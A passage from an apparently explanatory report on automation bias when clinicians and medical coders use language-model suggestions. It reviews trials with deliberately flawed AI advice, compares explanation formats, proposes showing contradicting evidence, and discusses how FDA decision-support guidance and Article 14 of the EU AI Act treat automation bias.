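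*To Believe or Not To Believe* more closely resembles a coder's choice between a key sentence and the complete record. One group could check the AI's answers against a whole PDF, another saw the passages that a search had ranked highest, and a third received support from a language model. The groups took different amounts of time. Participants who trusted the AI more also accepted more of its answers (correlation 0.57), but trust in the supporting information was almost uncorrelated with acceptance (0.06). So asking coders whether they trust the quotations would probably reveal little about how many wrong codes they accept.

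### Physicians with wrong advice from language models

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial that ran in Pakistan from June to August 2025. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of AI training, which included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70 percent of physicians in each group consulted the recommendations.

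Three other physicians, who did not know which group each answer came from, scored the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. The average score was 84.9 percent with error-free advice and 73.3 percent with flawed advice, an adjusted difference of 14.0 points (95 percent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). For the first-choice diagnosis alone, the adjusted difference was 18.3 points. If the inserted errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the overall score on those cases fell by about 28 points.

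Every physician in the trial had access to advice, so the trial doesn't show how they would have done without it. Part of the difference may come from losing good advice on three cases rather than from following bad advice. The trial also didn't vary the explanation. It does show that training doesn't make physicians immune to wrong recommendations, even when they choose whether to look at them.

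*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review, describes a simulation with 223 healthcare professionals. Correct AI support made participants about ten times as likely to decide accurately, while incorrect recommendations pushed their accuracy significantly below the baseline. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, a language model's lists of possible diagnoses helped less experienced physicians but not specialists. Biased answers markedly reduced the benefit, and asking the model for further reasoning did not restore it.

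### A study in which explanations helped

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) report the most favorable result for explanations in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to four groups and gave them all the same 20 cases, each with a short description and one or two scans. One group worked without AI. The other three each received GPT-4's advice in a different form: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

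| Format of the advice | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI, points (95% CI) | Wrong diagnoses followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 75% | 5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) | 25.0–30.6% |
| List of five | 65% for the first diagnosis | 2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) | 63.3–80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) | 30.4% |

In the last column, the lower figure in each range is for wrong diagnoses with a correct explanation, and the higher figure is for wrong diagnoses with a wrong explanation. Step-by-step reasoning never combined a wrong diagnosis with a correct explanation.

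Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists identify errors. It did help compared with the list of diagnoses, where radiologists usually followed the first diagnosis even when it was wrong. But they followed wrong diagnoses about as often with step-by-step reasoning as with almost no explanation. GPT-4 gave only four wrong diagnoses in the step-by-step format, so a modest difference could have gone undetected.

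Some of the gain came from better advice, because GPT-4 was more accurate when it reasoned step by step. On the cases where its diagnosis and explanation were equally right or wrong in all three formats, radiologists scored 94.0 percent with the reasoning and 95.8 percent with the list. Spitzer and colleagues point out that this comparison excludes the cases where the format mattered most, and a separate analysis that adjusted for whether the advice was correct still favoured the reasoning. GPT-4 alone outscored every group of radiologists, so following it more often would usually have improved their results.

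Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning followed 94.0 percent of correct diagnoses when the explanation was wrong, compared with 90.8 percent when it was correct. This is the most worrying result for anyone who relies on key sentences, because the radiologists seem to have judged the diagnosis without giving much weight to whether the reasons were sound. A coder who does the same would accept a correct code with a bad quotation, which does little harm, but would also overlook a bad quotation as a sign that a code is wrong.

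### How a key sentence could mislead a coder

These experiments make it plausible that a key sentence could cause errors in three ways, but none has been tested on coders reviewing codes.

A highlighted sentence may draw attention away from the passage that contradicts it. In the earlier pneumonia example, a coder shown Monday's note may stop there, whereas one who had to search the record might reach Thursday's, which rules the disease out. This would fit the results in *HoT*, where users shown highlights took less time and did worse on wrong answers. But *HoT* did not measure which parts of the text users read, and the results would be the same if users read everything and gave the highlighted facts more weight. Recording which pages coders open, or tracking their eye movements, would distinguish between these explanations.

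Because the quotation is real, coders may also think that someone has already verified the code. Kayser and colleagues found over-reliance, which suggests that explanations in words can be persuasive. But their text was generated, so the study doesn't show whether a real quotation is more persuasive than a paraphrase or a reason the software made up. An experiment could show coders the same wrong code with a quotation, with a paraphrase and with no text.

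Checking also takes effort. Reading the sentence takes a few seconds, but finding out whether a later note contradicts it may mean opening several documents. If a record has 15 codes and each check takes 30 seconds, the checks take seven and a half minutes, about as long as a coder in Scotland has for the whole case. This part of the account has some support outside coding, since *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to AI more often when its output is harder to verify. In coding, the effect should be strongest for codes that depend on the whole record, such as those with "without complications" in the title.

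### What might reduce the errors

The most direct remedy is to show contrary passages as well as supporting ones. In the pneumonia example, the screen would show both Monday's and Thursday's notes. LLM-codex already scores sentences for contradicting a code but doesn't show them to the coder. Kayser and colleagues' results offer some indirect support for this remedy, because a second kind of explanation reduced over-reliance on the written one.

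How the screen presents the contradiction also matters. In *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026), English, German and Chinese speakers rated the accuracy of a false statement before and after reading a language model's response. Most of the models' ways of pushing back did not reliably make it clear to readers that the statement was inaccurate. A contrary sentence in a long list of evidence could have as little effect. A coding system should probably put that sentence next to the code, under a plain label such as "Later note disagrees", though this design needs its own trial. The software will also miss some contradictions, and coders who get used to the label may take its absence as proof that there are none.

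The software could also return "no evidence found", but the experiments described here did not test whether reviewers respond well to that message. They might take it as a reason to delete a correct code whose evidence is in another document. The message should therefore name the documents the software searched, so that reviewers know which ones remain to be checked. It would not help them catch wrong codes that come with a relevant quotation.

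Another option is to make reviewers commit to a judgement before they see the suggestion. They would then have a reason to question a code that differs from their own. But the advice may come too late to help. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which diagnostic suggestions significantly improved accuracy when physicians saw them before forming a hypothesis, but made little difference afterwards. However, *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* reports a sign of over-reliance in a randomised simulation where suggestions appeared while physicians were still gathering information.

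Having coders judge every record before they see the software's suggestion would also use up most of the time that tools such as Easy-ICD are supposed to save. A hospital could reserve this extra step for codes that raise the payment, or for a random sample of records. The sample would show how often coders change a correct judgement to a wrong one after seeing the suggestion.

Contrary passages are the best of these options to test first. They address the most dangerous case, a wrong code backed by a relevant quotation, and they don't require coders to do the work twice. Training is cheaper and easier to introduce, but the trial in Pakistan gives little reason to rely on it.

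### How US rules treat a reviewable basis

US law gives software developers a reason to show the basis for a recommendation. In 2016, Congress excluded some decision support software from the definition of a medical device. The Food and Drug Administration's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets that exclusion. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) reports that the agency replaced its 2022 guidance on 6 January 2026. The agency issued another version on 29 January, which Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026) transcribes.

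Software must meet four criteria to qualify for the exclusion. The fourth is that the developer intends health care professionals to be able to review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that they don't rely primarily on the software. FDA recommends that developers describe in plain language how the software works, which data it uses and how well it performed in validation studies. The output should also include relevant patient information and identify missing or unexpected data. A key sentence could supply part of the patient information, and "no evidence found" would fit the advice on missing data, but neither would be enough without the other recommended information.

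FDA defines automation bias as the tendency to over-rely on an automated suggestion. It counts two kinds of error: following incorrect advice, and failing to act because the software gave no prompt. A coder who misses a diagnosis because the software didn't suggest it makes the second kind of error, and a key sentence cannot help because there is no suggestion for it to support. FDA also considers professionals unlikely to have time to review the basis for a recommendation in urgent situations, so software for critical, time-sensitive decisions does not meet the fourth criterion. According to National Law Review, earlier guidance dealt with urgency mainly under the third criterion, which concerns the type of recommendation.

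The guidance is not binding, and it focuses on whether professionals have the information to review a recommendation. FDA says developers may need usability testing in some cases, but it doesn't ask for a trial showing that users reject wrong recommendations. This matters because, in Jabbour and colleagues' study, biased models lowered clinicians' accuracy by 9.1 points even when heat maps gave them more information about the basis of each prediction.

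Billing software falls under a different exclusion. The statute, as quoted in FDA's *Step 2*, excludes software intended for administrative support of a health care facility, including processing claims or billing information. FDA's *Examples of Software Functions That Are NOT Medical Devices* lists apps that determine billing codes, such as ICD-9. A tool that only suggests ICD-10 codes for a claim therefore doesn't have to meet the fourth criterion, and FDA doesn't require it to show coders any evidence.

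The same product might also advise clinicians, for example by detecting the rise in creatinine and recommending that a doctor consider acute kidney injury while the patient is still in hospital. The administrative exclusion would probably not cover that function, because it supports a diagnosis. FDA assesses each function of a product separately, so the billing function could remain outside its oversight.

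### Automation bias in the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or override it. Providers must also enable overseers to remain aware that they may rely on the output automatically or too much, which the article calls automation bias, especially when the system gives information or recommendations for human decisions.

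Awareness is a modest requirement given the experiments. Wrong recommendations still affected the diagnoses of the physicians in Pakistan, who had recently been trained to evaluate AI output critically. The article does not spell it out, but a provider who wanted to show that oversight works would have to measure how often users accept wrong output.

Article 14 may not apply to coding software. The Act treats AI as high-risk if it is a regulated product that needs an outside assessment, such as certain medical devices, or a safety component of one. It also treats AI as high-risk if its use is on a separate list, which includes emergency triage and health insurance pricing but not the assignment of billing codes in hospitals. Software that only prepares codes for a hospital's claims would probably fall outside the high-risk rules, unless it qualified as a medical device.
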